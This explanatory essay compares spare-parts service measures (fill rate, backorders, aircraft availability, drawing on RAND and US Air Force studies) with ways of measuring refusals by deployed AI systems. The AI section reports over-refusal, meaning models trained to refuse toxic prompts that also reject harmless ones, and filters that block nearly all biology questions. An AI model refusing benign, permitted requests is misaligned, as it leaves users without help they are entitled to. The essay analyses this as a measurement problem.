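# Fill rate, availability and the choice of metrics for deployed AI systems

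## Spare parts, service measures and AI refusals: the basics

Fill rate and availability both measure how well a stock of spare parts serves the machines that need them. Much of the theory behind them dates from the 1960s, when RAND, an American research organisation, studied the supply of parts to US Air Force bases. Companies that run AI systems now face a similar choice about what to count, because a system can fail its users by refusing a harmless request and can cause harm by answering a dangerous one. Air bases are the simpler case, and most of the vocabulary comes from work on them.

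### The parts cycle

Suppose a radar unit fails on an aircraft. A mechanic removes it and asks the base store for a replacement. If the store has one on the shelf, it issues the part and the mechanic fits it. If not, the store records a backorder, which is a demand still waiting for its part. The failed unit goes to the base workshop for repair. If the workshop can't repair it, the base ships it to a depot, a central facility that serves several bases, and requests a working one in return. Either way, the base eventually gets a working part, which goes to a waiting aircraft or, if there is none, onto the shelf.

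*METRIC* (Sherbrooke, 1966) models this arrangement of bases and depot for recoverable items, the Air Force's term for parts worth repairing. These parts are typically expensive and seldom fail, and the Air Force had about $5 billion invested in them at the time. It makes little sense to batch orders for such parts, so each time a mechanic asks for a unit, the base starts repairing one unit or orders one replacement. Logisticians call this one-for-one replacement.

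A demand is a request for one unit of a part, so *Alternative Measures of Supply Performance* (Brooks, Gillen and Lu, 1969) counts a request for two units as two demands. The stock level is the number of spare units that planners assign to the base for that part. It includes units on their way back as well as units on the shelf, so it does not drop when the store issues one. If the stock level is three and no units are on their way back, all three are on the shelf. After one demand, two are on the shelf and one is on its way back, and after three demands the shelf is empty. If a fourth aircraft needs the part before any unit has come back, the store has a backorder, and the next unit to arrive goes straight to an aircraft.

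How often that happens depends heavily on the resupply time, which is the time from a demand for a part until its replacement reaches the store. For a part that is always repaired at the base, this is the repair time in the base workshop. For a part that always comes from the depot, it is the time to order and ship one, plus any wait while the depot has none to send. Many parts are sometimes repaired at the base and sometimes supplied by the depot, so planners average the two times, weighted by how often each happens. The longer the resupply time, the more units are away from the shelf at any given moment.

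A base can therefore own spares and still have none to issue because, as Sherbrooke stresses, every spare may be in the workshop or at the depot when the next failure occurs. He counts backorders only at bases, for instance when an aircraft is missing a part. A shortage at the depot matters to him insofar as it keeps a base waiting.

Fill rate is the share of demands that the store meets from stock as soon as they arrive. Availability is the share of machines that are fit for use at a random moment. Fill rate can be calculated from the store's own records, without any information about the condition of the machines.

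### Measures, targets and incentives

People who argue about such numbers often confuse measures, targets and contractual incentives. A measure is a number that describes performance, such as the 87% of demands that the store met from stock last quarter. A target is the value that someone wants the measure to reach over a stated period, such as 90% in every quarter. A contractual incentive ties money to the target, so that a company running the store earns a bonus above 90% and loses part of its fee below it.

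Online services work the same way. A hosting company can measure its uptime, which is the share of time that the service responds, regardless of what the response contains. It can set a target of 99.95%, and it can promise customers 10% off their bill for any month in which uptime falls short. The measure is the same at each step, but more depends on it.

That changes how much a flaw in the measure matters. An officer who reads a fill rate each week can also walk out to the flight line, see which aircraft are idle and ask why. A contractor whose fee depends on the fill rate has a reason to raise it by any means the contract permits, and some of those means may do little for the aircraft. This can happen without dishonesty if the contractor simply spends its budget according to the contract's terms.

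Measures also differ in what they count. Fill rate is a process measure, which counts steps toward a goal, such as parts issued. Availability is an outcome measure, which counts the goal itself, such as aircraft ready to fly. Brooks and colleagues say that the purpose of supplying spare parts is to keep aircraft ready, and that the supply system's performance matters only insofar as it does so. Yet when they wrote, the Air Force was using fill rate as a measure of base supply.

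There are decent reasons to use process measures. They tend to be easier to collect and predict, and Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that RAND's own studies had favoured measures that were convenient to compute. They also depend more on what one party controls. An aircraft may be on the ground because the store lacks a part, but it may equally be waiting for a mechanic or an inspection, and it would be unfair to blame the store for all of that time. An outcome measure is closer to what the customer wants, but it is harder to tell whose performance it reflects.

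### Requests, refusals and filters

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to reply to written requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model made by OpenAI, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Deployment means making the system available for its intended use. A deployed model is one that people are using, sometimes indirectly, as when a shop runs its customer service chatbot on another company's model. Below, "provider" means the company that supplies the model.

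Most requests are benign, meaning that a helpful answer would do no harm. A harmful request is one for help with something that would injure people or seriously break the law, such as building a weapon. The two can look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the alarming word "kill" but is an ordinary question about stopping a program written in the Python language.

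Other cases are hard even for a careful reader. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions the blood pressure drug captopril. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, which is the kind of knowledge specialists call dual-use. A request for help with such research could come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner, and the text alone may not show which.

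A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help, either openly or by talking around the question. In a partial refusal, the model withholds the dangerous detail and helps with the rest. A provider can make two kinds of error, refusing benign requests and giving harmful answers to harmful ones, and each has its own rate.

Providers influence refusals in two main ways, the first of which is safety training. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, developers train it further to behave as they want, which includes refusing harmful requests. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies and the model learns from the ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) caution in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the ratings can be inconsistent or mistaken, and that it is hard to specify the desired behaviour precisely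 enough to cover the range of real uses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains that when developers push a model to reject more toxic prompts, it may also start to reject harmless prompts that resemble them.

The other way is a filter separate from the model. Engineers usually call it a classifier. It is a smaller AI system that checks requests, replies or both for prohibited content and intervenes when it finds some. A filter can make a false positive, stopping something harmless, or a false negative, letting something harmful through. Its designers can set it to also catch material that is very probably innocent, as a safety margin.

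Anthropic used a wide margin of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company says it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic, the filters intervened in under 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. In August it redrew the biology boundary, which cut interventions there by about 85% in its tests.

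A count of refusals also depends on what happens after a filter intervenes. With Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which may well answer it. The user then gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one, and the count could miss the event.

Providers commonly use training and filters together, so that one can catch what the other misses. OpenAI, for instance, describes combining trained refusals, system-level filters and detection after the fact. A customer whose request fails may be unable to tell which layer caused the failure.

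### Test prompts and AI judges

A store can compute its fill rate from the demands that mechanics actually make. AI developers more often use a test set, a fixed collection of prompts for which someone has decided in advance how the model should respond. Some sets contain harmful requests, which the model should decline, and others contain benign ones that merely sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses two sets of the second kind, with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, spread over ten sensitive categories. Unlike a store's fill rate, a model's rate depends on whether the tester picked harder or easier prompts.

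The tester must also decide what to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, covers harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gives separate results for the model with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. Both sets of results leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in live use, so neither shows exactly what a customer would encounter. Some tests consist of a single request, while others are conversations in which a second Claude model plays a user who tries, step by step, to lead the tested model towards something harmful.

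There are usually too many replies for people to read, so the easy solution is to look for stock phrases. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals and counts a close match as a refusal. This method counts a reply as a refusal even if it opens with an apology and then gives a full answer, and it may count a polite evasion in unusual words as an answer.

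The alternative is an AI judge, a second language model that reads each reply and labels it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a judge to label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal against the model when the prompt was benign. OpenAI also scores replies with an automated grader, according to a 2025 report in the trade publication eWeek. A judge can catch evasions that a list of phrases would miss, but its labels depend on the instructions it is given, and it can be wrong.

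Even a perfectly consistent judge needs a rule for deciding which replies are harmful. Anthropic describes a test in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such replies discouraged drug use, but the company's grading still flagged them for their procedural detail, under a standard it calls deliberately conservative. A public health worker might well have judged them acceptable. The error rate a provider publishes therefore depends on the grading standard as well as on the model.

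This matters more because the numbers may be used outside the companies that produce them. A hospital or government department that buys an AI service may want to write some of them into a contract, as an air force does with its parts supplier. It would then have to accept whatever those numbers don't measure. Which numbers could such a customer hold an AI provider to, and what would each leave unmeasured?

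## What fill rate and availability each count

Logistics has several measures of service with similar names, and they can give quite different figures for the same store over the same weeks. A measure may count deliveries, demands, hours, waiting customers or machines, so a customer who wants to write one into a contract needs to know which it counts.

### Cycles, units and hours

*Inventory Systems*, a textbook chapter on stock control, calculates three of them from a single example. If each time period in the example is a day, a store has average demand of 4 units a day and receives a delivery every 10 days. Over four delivery cycles, customers ask for 160 units. The store runs out twice, owing customers 20 units at the end of one cycle and 10 at the end of another.

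The cycle service level is the share of replenishment cycles in which the store does not run out. The store got through two of its four cycles without running out, so its cycle service level is 50%. Fill rate is the share of units demanded that the store supplies from the shelf, which was 130 of 160, or 81%. The ready rate is the share of time during which at least one unit is on the shelf. The shelf was empty on 6 of the 40 days, so the ready rate is 85%. A supplier's promise of 85% is therefore unclear unless the supplier says which measure it means.

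The names are not fully standard either. Sherbrooke uses "ready rate" for the share of items that have no backorder. An empty shelf with nobody waiting is therefore a failure only under the textbook definition. Below, "ready rate" has the textbook meaning.

For expensive aircraft parts, two of these measures can be set aside. A base that replaces such parts one at a time has no batches, and so no replenishment cycles in the ordinary sense. If demands arrive at random, the ready rate equals the fill rate. Brooks and colleagues explain that the stock on the shelf at any moment depends only on earlier demands, so the shelf is no more likely to be empty when a new demand arrives than at any random time. In the textbook example, the two rates differ because customers asked for 5 units a day while the shelf was empty, compared with an average of 4.

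### A year in the life of one part

None of these measures depends on how long an unlucky customer waits. Ewing's doctoral thesis on spare parts for Sun Microsystems computers, *A Systems Approach to Optimize a Multi-Echelon Repairable Item Inventory System*, shows the difference by following one part through a year.

The store begins the year with one unit, which a customer takes about eight weeks in. A second demand arrives at the end of March and a third at the end of June, and the store can fill neither. One replacement arrives at the end of September and another at the end of December. The store met one demand in three from stock, so its fill rate is 33%.

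The average number of backorders is the number of customers waiting, averaged over the year. Nobody was waiting in the first quarter, one customer was waiting in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The average is therefore (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or one backorder.

If the two replacements had arrived one day after the second and third demands, the fill rate would still be 33%, because the part would still have been out of stock for two of the three demands. But the average number of backorders would fall from 1 to about 0.005. Brooks and colleagues give the extreme case of a store that never has the part on the shelf but always obtains one within three minutes. Its fill rate is zero, even though pilots would have no reason to complain.

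### Backorders and waiting time

Expected backorders are the average number of demands waiting at a random moment. They have an exact relation to the time that customers wait:

expected backorders = demand rate × average wait per demand

The average wait includes the demands that the store meets at once, which count as zero. In Ewing's year the three customers waited zero, six and six months, an average of four months, or a third of a year. Multiplying three demands a year by a third of a year gives an average of one backorder, as before.

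The relation holds because there are two ways to add up the same waiting. One can total the days that each customer waited, or total the number of customers waiting on each day. Both give the same number of customer-days. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives average backorders, and dividing it by the number of demands gives the average wait. Brooks and colleagues describe both ways of measuring backorders at a base, one from the duration of each shortage and one from a daily count. Sherbrooke uses the relation inside his model, dividing the expected number of delayed units at the depot by the demand rate to find how long a base will wait.

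One more step shows where fill rate fits. The average wait is the share of customers who have to wait, multiplied by how long those customers wait on average. Since the share who have to wait is one minus the fill rate,

expected backorders = demand rate × (1 − fill rate) × average wait of those who wait

Fill rate therefore supplies one factor out of three. A planner who watches only that factor can improve it while the last one grows. (Users of an AI system have a wait of their own after a wrongful refusal, which may cost one person ten seconds and another a week.)

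### Palm's theorem

Planners need to predict these numbers before they buy parts. They can do so using a result that Conny Palm, a Swedish engineer who studied telephone traffic, published in 1938. Klinger (1994), in *The Application of a Readiness-Based Sparing Model to Foreign Military Sales*, gives the conditions. Demands for a part follow a Poisson process, arriving independently of one another at a constant average rate λ. Resupply times are random, with average T, and are independent of each other and of the demands. A repair bench is always available, so no broken unit queues for repair.

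Let X be the number of units in resupply at a random moment, once the system has settled down. Palm's theorem states that X has a Poisson distribution with mean m = λT:

P(X = x) = e^(−m) · m^x ÷ x!

The formula uses only the average resupply time. If one workshop always takes ten days and another takes anywhere from two days to a month but averages ten, the distribution of missing units is the same for both. This helps planners, who can often estimate an average repair time but seldom know much about its spread.

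The conditions are approximations. Ewing defends the assumption of a free repair bench by arguing that repair shops usually have ample capacity for the few units that fail. Poisson demand is harder to defend. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, but Sherbrooke estimated from Air Force data that the variance of demand was one and a half to two times the mean, so failures came in clumps. His model therefore lets each customer ask for several units at once, using an extension of Palm's result from *The (s-1,s) Inventory Policy Under Compound Poisson Demand* (Feeney and Sherbrooke, 1966). The simple Poisson version is enough to show how the measures behave.

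The stock level, s, includes units in resupply as well as units on the shelf. So if X is less than s, there are s − X units on the shelf, and the store can fill the next demand. If X is greater than s, the shelf is empty and X − s customers are waiting. This gives the two formulas on which everything below depends:

fill rate = P(X ≤ s − 1)

expected backorders = E[max(X − s, 0)]

The second is the average of X − s, counted as zero when X does not exceed s. Suppose a part fails once a month on average and takes 30 days to replace, so m = 1.

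| Spares | Fill rate | Expected backorders | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 30 days |
| 1 | 37% | 0.368 | 11 days |
| 2 | 74% | 0.104 | 3.1 days |
| 3 | 92% | 0.023 | 0.7 days |

For a single part, each extra spare raises the fill rate and reduces backorders. The two measures conflict when a planner has to choose between parts.

### From backorders to grounded aircraft

A backorder matters because it keeps a machine out of use. Supply availability is the share of machines not out of use for lack of a spare part. Operational availability, called simply "availability" here, also counts time lost to maintenance. Hunt's *Availability Model for Shipboard Equipment* takes this broader view of naval missile systems, allowing for repair time and operating conditions as well as logistics.

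Suppose that in a typical 100 days an aircraft is fit to fly for 90, waits for parts for 6 and is under maintenance for 4. Its supply availability is 94% and its operational availability is 90%. Even if every part were always in stock, operational availability could rise only to about 96%, because the aircraft would still need 4 days of maintenance for every 90 days it is fit to fly. Other sources use the terms more loosely. Klinger counts an aircraft as available if it is missing no repairable part, so her "aircraft availability" is a form of supply availability.

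She also sets out how to calculate it from backorders. Take a fleet of N aircraft, each of which carries one unit of every part, and let Bᵢ be the expected backorders for part i. If shortages are spread evenly over the fleet, the chance that a given aircraft is missing part i is Bᵢ ÷ N. If shortages of different parts are also independent, the chance that it is missing nothing is the product over all parts:

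supply availability = (1 − B₁/N) × (1 − B₂/N) × …

When backorders are few relative to the number of aircraft, this product is close to one minus total backorders divided by N. A planner who minimises total backorders therefore nearly maximises supply availability, and the sum is much easier to work with than the product. Houtum and Kranenburg (2015), in *Basic Multi-Item, Single-Location Inventory Model*, build their model around total backorders for this reason, describing the measure as directly related to system availability. Basten and van Houtum (2013), in *System-oriented inventory models for spare parts*, survey the field and find that such system-wide measures are the general practice for spare parts, because downtime is often very expensive.

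The approach is still used. Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024), a trade magazine, summarises RAND research that follows the same steps: a Poisson forecast of failures, then expected backorders, then aircraft availability, and finally a ranked list of parts to buy.

Brooks and colleagues define two further measures for an air base. One is the average number of aircraft grounded for lack of parts, which the Air Force called NORS, for "not operationally ready, supply". The other is the operational rate, the probability that the base has no backorders at a random moment. Its weakness is that it counts ten grounded aircraft the same as one.

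### One spare, two parts

Sherbrooke describes, without numbers, a simple case where fill rate and backorders lead to opposite purchases. As a numerical example, ten aircraft each carry one unit of part A and one of part B. Across the fleet, each part fails once a month on average, and the two cost the same. The base repairs A in 3 days but has to send B to the depot, and a replacement takes 30 days. With a 30-day month, the mean number of units in resupply is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The base can afford one spare.

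If it buys a spare A, it fills a demand for A whenever no unit of A is in resupply, which has a probability of e^(−0.1), or 90%. It fills no demands for B. Because the two parts are in equal demand, the overall fill rate is half of 90%, or 45%. If it buys a spare B instead, it fills e^(−1), or 37%, of the demands for B and none of those for A, so the overall fill rate is 18%.

A part with no spare has as many backorders as it has units in resupply, so there is an average of one backorder if B has no spare and only 0.1 if A has none.

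| | Buy a spare A | Buy a spare B |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rate | 45% | 18% |
| Expected backorders for A | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Expected backorders for B | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| Total expected backorders | 1.005 | 0.468 |
| Average wait | 15 days | 7 days |
| Supply availability | 90.0% | 95.4% |

A base that buys A has more than twice the fill rate, but its mechanics wait twice as long for parts and it has, on average, about half an aircraft more on the ground.

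Roughly speaking, a planner buys spares that will sit on the shelf when maximising fill rate, and spares that will be in use when minimising backorders. The first spare of a part adds to the fill rate when no unit is in resupply, because only then is the spare on the shelf for the next demand. That is true of A 90% of the time. The spare reduces backorders when at least one unit is in resupply, because an aircraft would otherwise be short of the part. That is true of A only about 10% of the time, and of B 63% of the time.

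The effect is stronger for parts with many units in resupply. If three units of a part are in resupply on average, the first spare raises its fill rate by only 5 percentage points, while the third raises it by 22. But the first spare reduces backorders by 0.95, and the third by only 0.58. Ewing warns that a planner who buys one unit at a time and looks only at fill rate may never stock a part that is already short.

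The availability figures assume that both parts are essential to flight, demand is Poisson, repairs do not queue, and fitting a part takes no time. They also assume that shortages fall evenly and independently across the fleet, which means that mechanics never take a part from one grounded aircraft to repair another. In practice mechanics often do this, which is called cannibalisation, but the assumption makes little difference here. Brooks and colleagues give a formula for the opposite extreme, in which mechanics always concentrate the shortages on as few aircraft as possible, and with the same numbers it gives 90.0% for A and 95.6% for B.

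The budget matters more. With money for three spares, both planners would buy one A and two Bs, though in a different order. They disagree in this example because money is short, and a real base holds hundreds of kinds of part, so the example cannot show how large the gap would be in practice. Brooks and colleagues set out to measure that gap in 1969.

### Sherbrooke's case against fill rate

Sherbrooke gave several reasons for choosing to minimise backorders, one being that they account for the length of a shortage. Under his criterion, one backorder that lasts ten days is as serious as ten that last one day each. He called this linear penalty the simplest assumption and did not claim more for it. It fits aircraft well, since the base loses ten aircraft-days either way. It would fit less well where a long shortage does disproportionate harm, for example if a squadron could absorb ten short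 absences but not one long one.

His second reason was that fill rate favours whatever the base can repair quickly, as in the case of the two parts. His third was that a planner who maximises fill rate puts nearly all the stock at the bases rather than the depot, and when a base does run out, the shortage lasts a very long time.

For example, suppose there is one spare for ten bases, each of which needs the part 0.1 times a month. Only the depot can repair the part, which takes a month, and shipping a replacement to a base takes another quarter of a month (both times are from Sherbrooke's illustration). If the spare is kept at one of the bases, that base can fill 88% of its demands, so the overall fill rate is about 9%. The other nine bases wait a month and a quarter every time. Total expected backorders are 1.13, and the average wait is 34 days.

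If the spare is kept at the depot instead, no base has one on the shelf, so the fill rate is zero. But the depot can send the spare to whichever base needs it, which reduces total expected backorders to 0.62 and the average wait to 19 days. Every base waits less, but the fill rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only requests filled immediately.

Sherbrooke thought the choice of measure sometimes made little difference. In earlier work on a single base, where every part took equally long to repair, he had found an example in which the best stock was nearly the same for every measure. Adding a depot and unequal repair times made the best stock depend more on the measure. He also reported, with some caution, that in his experiments stock chosen to minimise backorders seemed to do well on other measures, while stock chosen for other measures did not necessarily do well on backorders.

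He conceded that backorders are harder to measure objectively than fill rate. One can estimate them by counting the demands waiting at a random moment, but it may be hard to keep the moment random. If a store's staff know that the count takes place on the last day of the month, for instance, they have an incentive to rush parts out the day before. An accurate log of when each shortage began and ended would avoid this problem.

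### The case for fill rate

Fill rate is easy to measure, which is a serious advantage in a contract because both parties can check the store's records. Supply availability requires much more information. Ewing points out that a supplier would need to know the number and type of machines each store serves, and may not have a complete list.

Fill rate is also easier to understand. Ewing observes that a stock manager knows how to interpret a fill rate of 33% but will not necessarily know whether an expected backorder of one is good or bad. That depends on whether the store serves five machines or five thousand.

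A low backorder total also doesn't guarantee that every customer is well served. Ewing notes that minimising backorders across a whole system can leave some stores with low fill rates for certain parts, typically expensive ones that seldom fail. That may be the right use of a limited budget, but it doesn't help a customer whose machine is down because one of those parts is out of stock.

In some situations, fill rate leaves out very little. Suppose a store that runs out of a part can always get one by courier the next day. Every customer who waits then waits about a day, so expected backorders are the demand rate × (1 − fill rate) × one day, which can be calculated from the fill rate once demand is known. Fill rate misleads when some shortages last far longer than others, as they do when a base repairs one part in its own workshop and sends another to a distant depot.

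### Allowing for a tolerable wait

Customers can often tolerate a short delay. The window fill rate is the share of demands that the store meets within a set time, such as two days. With a window of zero, it is the ordinary fill rate. Both are percentages that people can understand and check demand by demand, but the window fill rate also takes some account of waiting.

Firms use such measures. Raesen (2009), in *A time-based order fill rate model for spare parts*, develops a stock model for Vanderlande, a Dutch maker of baggage and warehouse systems. The model is built around the percentage of customer orders that Vanderlande's warehouse fills completely within a given time. Van Jaarsveld and Dollevoet (2011), in *Spare parts inventory control for an aircraft component repair shop*, study a shop whose market requires it to finish a certain share of repairs within set turnaround times.

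If resupply always takes exactly T days, allowing a wait of w days has the same effect as shortening resupply by w days. The window fill rate is therefore again P(X ≤ s − 1), but X now has mean λ(T − w). Once the window is as long as the resupply time, the store meets every demand within it, even if it holds no spares. By Palm's theorem, the earlier formulas needed only the average resupply time, but the window fill rate also depends on how much resupply times vary.

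Sherbrooke noticed in 1966 that the best choice of stock begins to change substantially if a planner accepts a delay of even a couple of days, and that with longer delays it comes to resemble the choice that minimises backorders. The two parts follow this pattern. With a two-day window, a spare A gives a window fill rate of 48% and a spare B gives 20%, so A still looks better. With a three-day window, the base can meet every demand for A from its own workshop without a spare. A spare B then gives the higher rate, 70% compared with 50% for a spare A.

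Adding one day to the window reverses the decision, although nothing about the aircraft or the workshop has changed. Whoever sets the window therefore has a lot of influence over what the supplier buys. The supplier also has little reason to hurry once a demand has missed the window, because a part that arrives on the fourth day counts the same as one that arrives on the fortieth.

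## How far the choice of measure changes the result

Brooks and colleagues used data on 488 repairable parts for the F-101, a jet fighter, to see how large the gap might be at a real base. RAND had already used the data in a field test at Hamilton Air Force Base in California. The parts ranged in cost from $12 to $28,500. Some had dozens of demands in the six months on record, and the researchers assumed half a demand for any part that had none. They also assumed Poisson demand and a resupply time of either 8 or 30 days, depending on the part.

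For each of ten budgets between $250,000 and $2 million, they calculated four stock plans. One plan gave the highest fill rate, one the fewest expected backorders, one the best chance of having no backorders, and one the fewest aircraft grounded for lack of parts. They then calculated how many aircraft each plan would leave grounded on average.

### Searching for the best plan

Three of the four plans were easy to compute. A store's fill rate is a sum of contributions from individual parts, so a planner can decide on each part separately by comparing what a spare adds with what it costs. With 1,000 parts and ten possible stock levels for each, that means checking 10,000 values. The number of grounded aircraft can't be split up by part, because it depends on which shortages occur together. A planner who tried every combination of stock levels would have to check 10^1000.

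Brooks and colleagues found a partial way around this. They replaced the number of grounded aircraft with a weighted sum that can be split up by part. They then found the best plan for that sum, used it to correct the weights, and repeated these steps until the weights settled. They could not guarantee that this method always finds the best plan, but in every case they tried, two opposite starting points led to the same answer. If the method did miss the best plan, the true gap between the measures is larger than the one they report.

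### Seven grounded aircraft at a 95% fill rate

The last four columns show the average number of grounded aircraft under each plan.

| Budget | Fill rate under the fill-rate plan | Fill-rate plan | Backorder plan | No-shortage plan | Grounded-aircraft plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 90% | 7.48 | – | 6.83 | 6.39 |
| $750,000 | 95% | 7.01 | 6.86 | 6.40 | 6.03 |
| $1,000,000 | 97% | 6.82 | 6.62 | 6.02 | 5.73 |
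| $1,250,000 | 98% | 6.56 | 6.60 | 5.54 | 5.49 |
| $1,750,000 | 99% | 5.09 | 5.05 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| $2,000,000 | 99% | 4.94 | 4.95 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

The budgets match only roughly. The backorder plan in the $1.25 million row cost $1.18 million. The one calculated for the $500,000 budget cost only $348,000, so the table omits it.

With about $750,000, a planner who aims for a high fill rate can fill 95% of demands immediately, but 7.01 aircraft are still grounded. A planner who aims to minimize grounded aircraft can get the number down to 6.03 for the same money. The second planner can also end up with slightly fewer grounded aircraft for less than half the money, reaching 6.39 with $500,000, while the first still has 6.56 after spending $1.249 million.

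The gap is close to one aircraft at every budget up to $1.25 million. Above that it almost disappears, and at $2 million all four plans give nearly the same result. The fill rate barely reflects this change. When the fill-rate planner's spending rises from $1.249 million to $1.649 million, the fill rate rises only from 98% to 99%, while the number of grounded aircraft falls by 1.4.

These results come from a model, and Brooks and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Nobody tested the four stocking plans at a real base. The differences between plans are more trustworthy than the totals. At $2 million, five aircraft remain grounded even though the store fills 99% of demands, which is odd. The program could not assign more than nine spares to any part, and this limit probably explains some of the five.

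### Why a tight budget matters

The choice of measure hardly matters when the budget is large, because a planner can buy enough spares of nearly every part. At $1.25 million, the fill-rate plan and the grounded-aircraft plan both include at least one spare for 98% of the parts. At $500,000, the fill-rate plan covers 72% of the parts and the grounded-aircraft plan only 50%, because more of its money goes to extra units of parts that fail often, including expensive ones.

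This makes sense because the calculation assumes that mechanics take parts from grounded aircraft whenever they can. Suppose a base is short of ten parts, and each aircraft carries one of each. If the ten parts are all different, mechanics can move the shortages onto one aircraft and get the other nine flying, but if they are all the same part, ten aircraft stay on the ground. A grounded aircraft therefore supplies one spare of each part, which is enough for parts that rarely fail. When money is short, some aircraft will be grounded anyway, so the planner can rely on them for those parts and spend the budget on parts that fail more often.

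The most expensive part on the list, at $28,500, shows how much the value of a purchase depends on the measure. It had 22 demands in six months and took 30 days to replace, so on average between three and four units were in resupply. With no spares, this part alone would keep that many aircraft on the ground, if each carries one. But by the fill rate formula, the first spare would let the store fill fewer than 3% of demands for the part, so a planner who looks only at fill rate would rank many other purchases above it.

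Cannibalisation also explains why the backorder plan does little better than the fill-rate plan, and slightly worse at about $1.25 million. Total backorders are a good guide to availability when shortages are spread evenly over the fleet. They are a poorer guide when mechanics concentrate the shortages, because ten backorders can then mean one grounded aircraft or ten. Whether mechanics did this made little difference in the earlier example with two parts, but it matters a great deal with 488. Of the three measures that are easy to compute, the chance of having no shortage did best. A plausible reason is that one badly stocked part makes that chance low, so the planner can't neglect any part.

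Part of the gap therefore comes from what the planner assumes about mechanics, rather than from the measure itself. Brooks and colleagues tested this by recalculating three of the plans, assuming that one aircraft was always available to strip for parts. At $1.25 million, the new fill-rate plan left 5.53 aircraft grounded instead of 6.56, almost matching the best possible plan. At about $750,000, the improvement was smaller, from 7.01 to 6.65. At $2 million, the new plan was worse than the old one, with 5.16 aircraft grounded instead of 4.94, because it relied on stripping an aircraft that the base could have avoided grounding. These figures leave out the hours that mechanics spend moving parts between aircraft.

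### The US Air Force in 1982

A later comparison covers the whole US Air Force instead of one base. Fisher, Hanks and colleagues (1983), in *Comparison of Aircraft Availability with Variable Safety Level Methods*, ran two computer models on the same data from March 1982. The model the Air Force had been using to decide which spares to buy targeted fill rate. The other targeted the availability of each type of aircraft.

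For the same $1.76 billion, the expected number of parts missing from aircraft was under 2,000 with the availability model and over 5,000 with the fill-rate model. The availability model could also match the fill-rate model's backorders for $350 million less. Both budgets included the same $1.11 billion of mandatory purchases, so the saving was more than half of the fill-rate model's discretionary spending.

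The effect varied widely between types of aircraft, even though each type had nearly the same budget under both models:

| Aircraft | Missing parts per aircraft, fill-rate model | Missing parts per aircraft, availability model | Availability, fill-rate model | Availability, availability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-3 radar aircraft | 4.50 | 0.60 | 1.0% | 55.0% |
| B-52 bomber | 1.58 | 0.30 | 20.7% | 73.9% |
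| F-16 fighter | 0.66 | 0.08 | 51.7% | 92.7% |
| T-37 trainer | 0.09 | 0.03 | 91.1% | 96.9% |

Fisher and colleagues found a simple formula that connects the two halves of the table. If b is the average number of missing parts per aircraft, then

supply availability ≈ e^(−b)

This closely approximates the earlier product formula for supply availability, as long as an aircraft is seldom missing any particular part. For the B-52, e^(−1.58) is about 21% and e^(−0.30) is about 74%, as in the table.

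The formula helps explain why complex aircraft do so badly under a fill-rate target. If a bomber and a trainer have the same fill rate, the bomber will usually be missing more parts at any moment because it has more parts that can fail, and one missing part is enough to ground it.

The availability figures in the table are projections and do not describe the actual fleet in 1982. They leave out war reserves and cannibalisation, both of which can keep real aircraft flying.

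The two models also differ in more than the measure. The fill-rate model treated a subassembly as if it were fitted directly to the aircraft, while the availability model treated it as part of a larger unit. For the F-106, an interceptor, the fill-rate model's solution included 34 extra subassemblies at $8,939 each, although the Air Force already had ample spares of the complete unit. A better parts list could have prevented this waste of about $300,000 without any change of target. The study does not separate this kind of saving from the effect of the measure.

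Fisher and colleagues scored the models by backorders rather than availability, to avoid favouring the model that aimed at availability. This choice was only partly neutral, because their own formula relates backorders to availability. They acknowledge that the availability model's win is therefore unsurprising, and say their purpose was to measure how large it was.

### Eight parts of a Coast Guard helicopter

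Rodriguez and Downer (1997), in *VMetric Spare Parts Optimization Model Validation*, tested VMetric for the US Coast Guard. VMetric is commercial, availability-based software built on Sherbrooke's later work. It adds spares one purchase at a time, choosing whichever improves availability most for its cost. The Coast Guard did not want to risk grounding rescue helicopters by testing it on them, so the researchers simulated its HH-60J helicopters, with eight air stations and a central depot. They included eight parts that had caused a lot of downtime or expense, and ran each stock plan through 50 simulated years.

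It was unclear how much stock the Coast Guard had been holding. The official allowances for the eight parts came to $13.0 million, but a check of the shelves, which left out parts in repair or on order, suggested $3.05 million. Rodriguez and Downer tested both figures.

Compared with the smaller stock, VMetric raised availability from 91.2% to 95.8% for slightly less money. It could also keep availability at 91.2% with 34% less stock. Compared with the larger stock, it raised availability only from 98.7% to 99.1%, but could match the old figure with 54% less stock. When stock is already large, better planning adds little availability and mostly saves money. These availability figures count only failures of the eight parts and assume that nothing else on the helicopter breaks.

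The stock lists show that much of the improvement came from holding fewer tactical data processors and more of the cheaper parts. The smaller stock had five of these processors, which made up almost half its value. They cost nearly $296,000 each and took the depot about nine days to repair. VMetric's plan kept one, but held 19 pitch trim assemblies instead of 6 because each took the depot about six months to repair. Availability also fell less under VMetric's plan when the researchers raised failure rates by 10%, dropping by 0.9 percentage points compared with 4.6 under the old stock.

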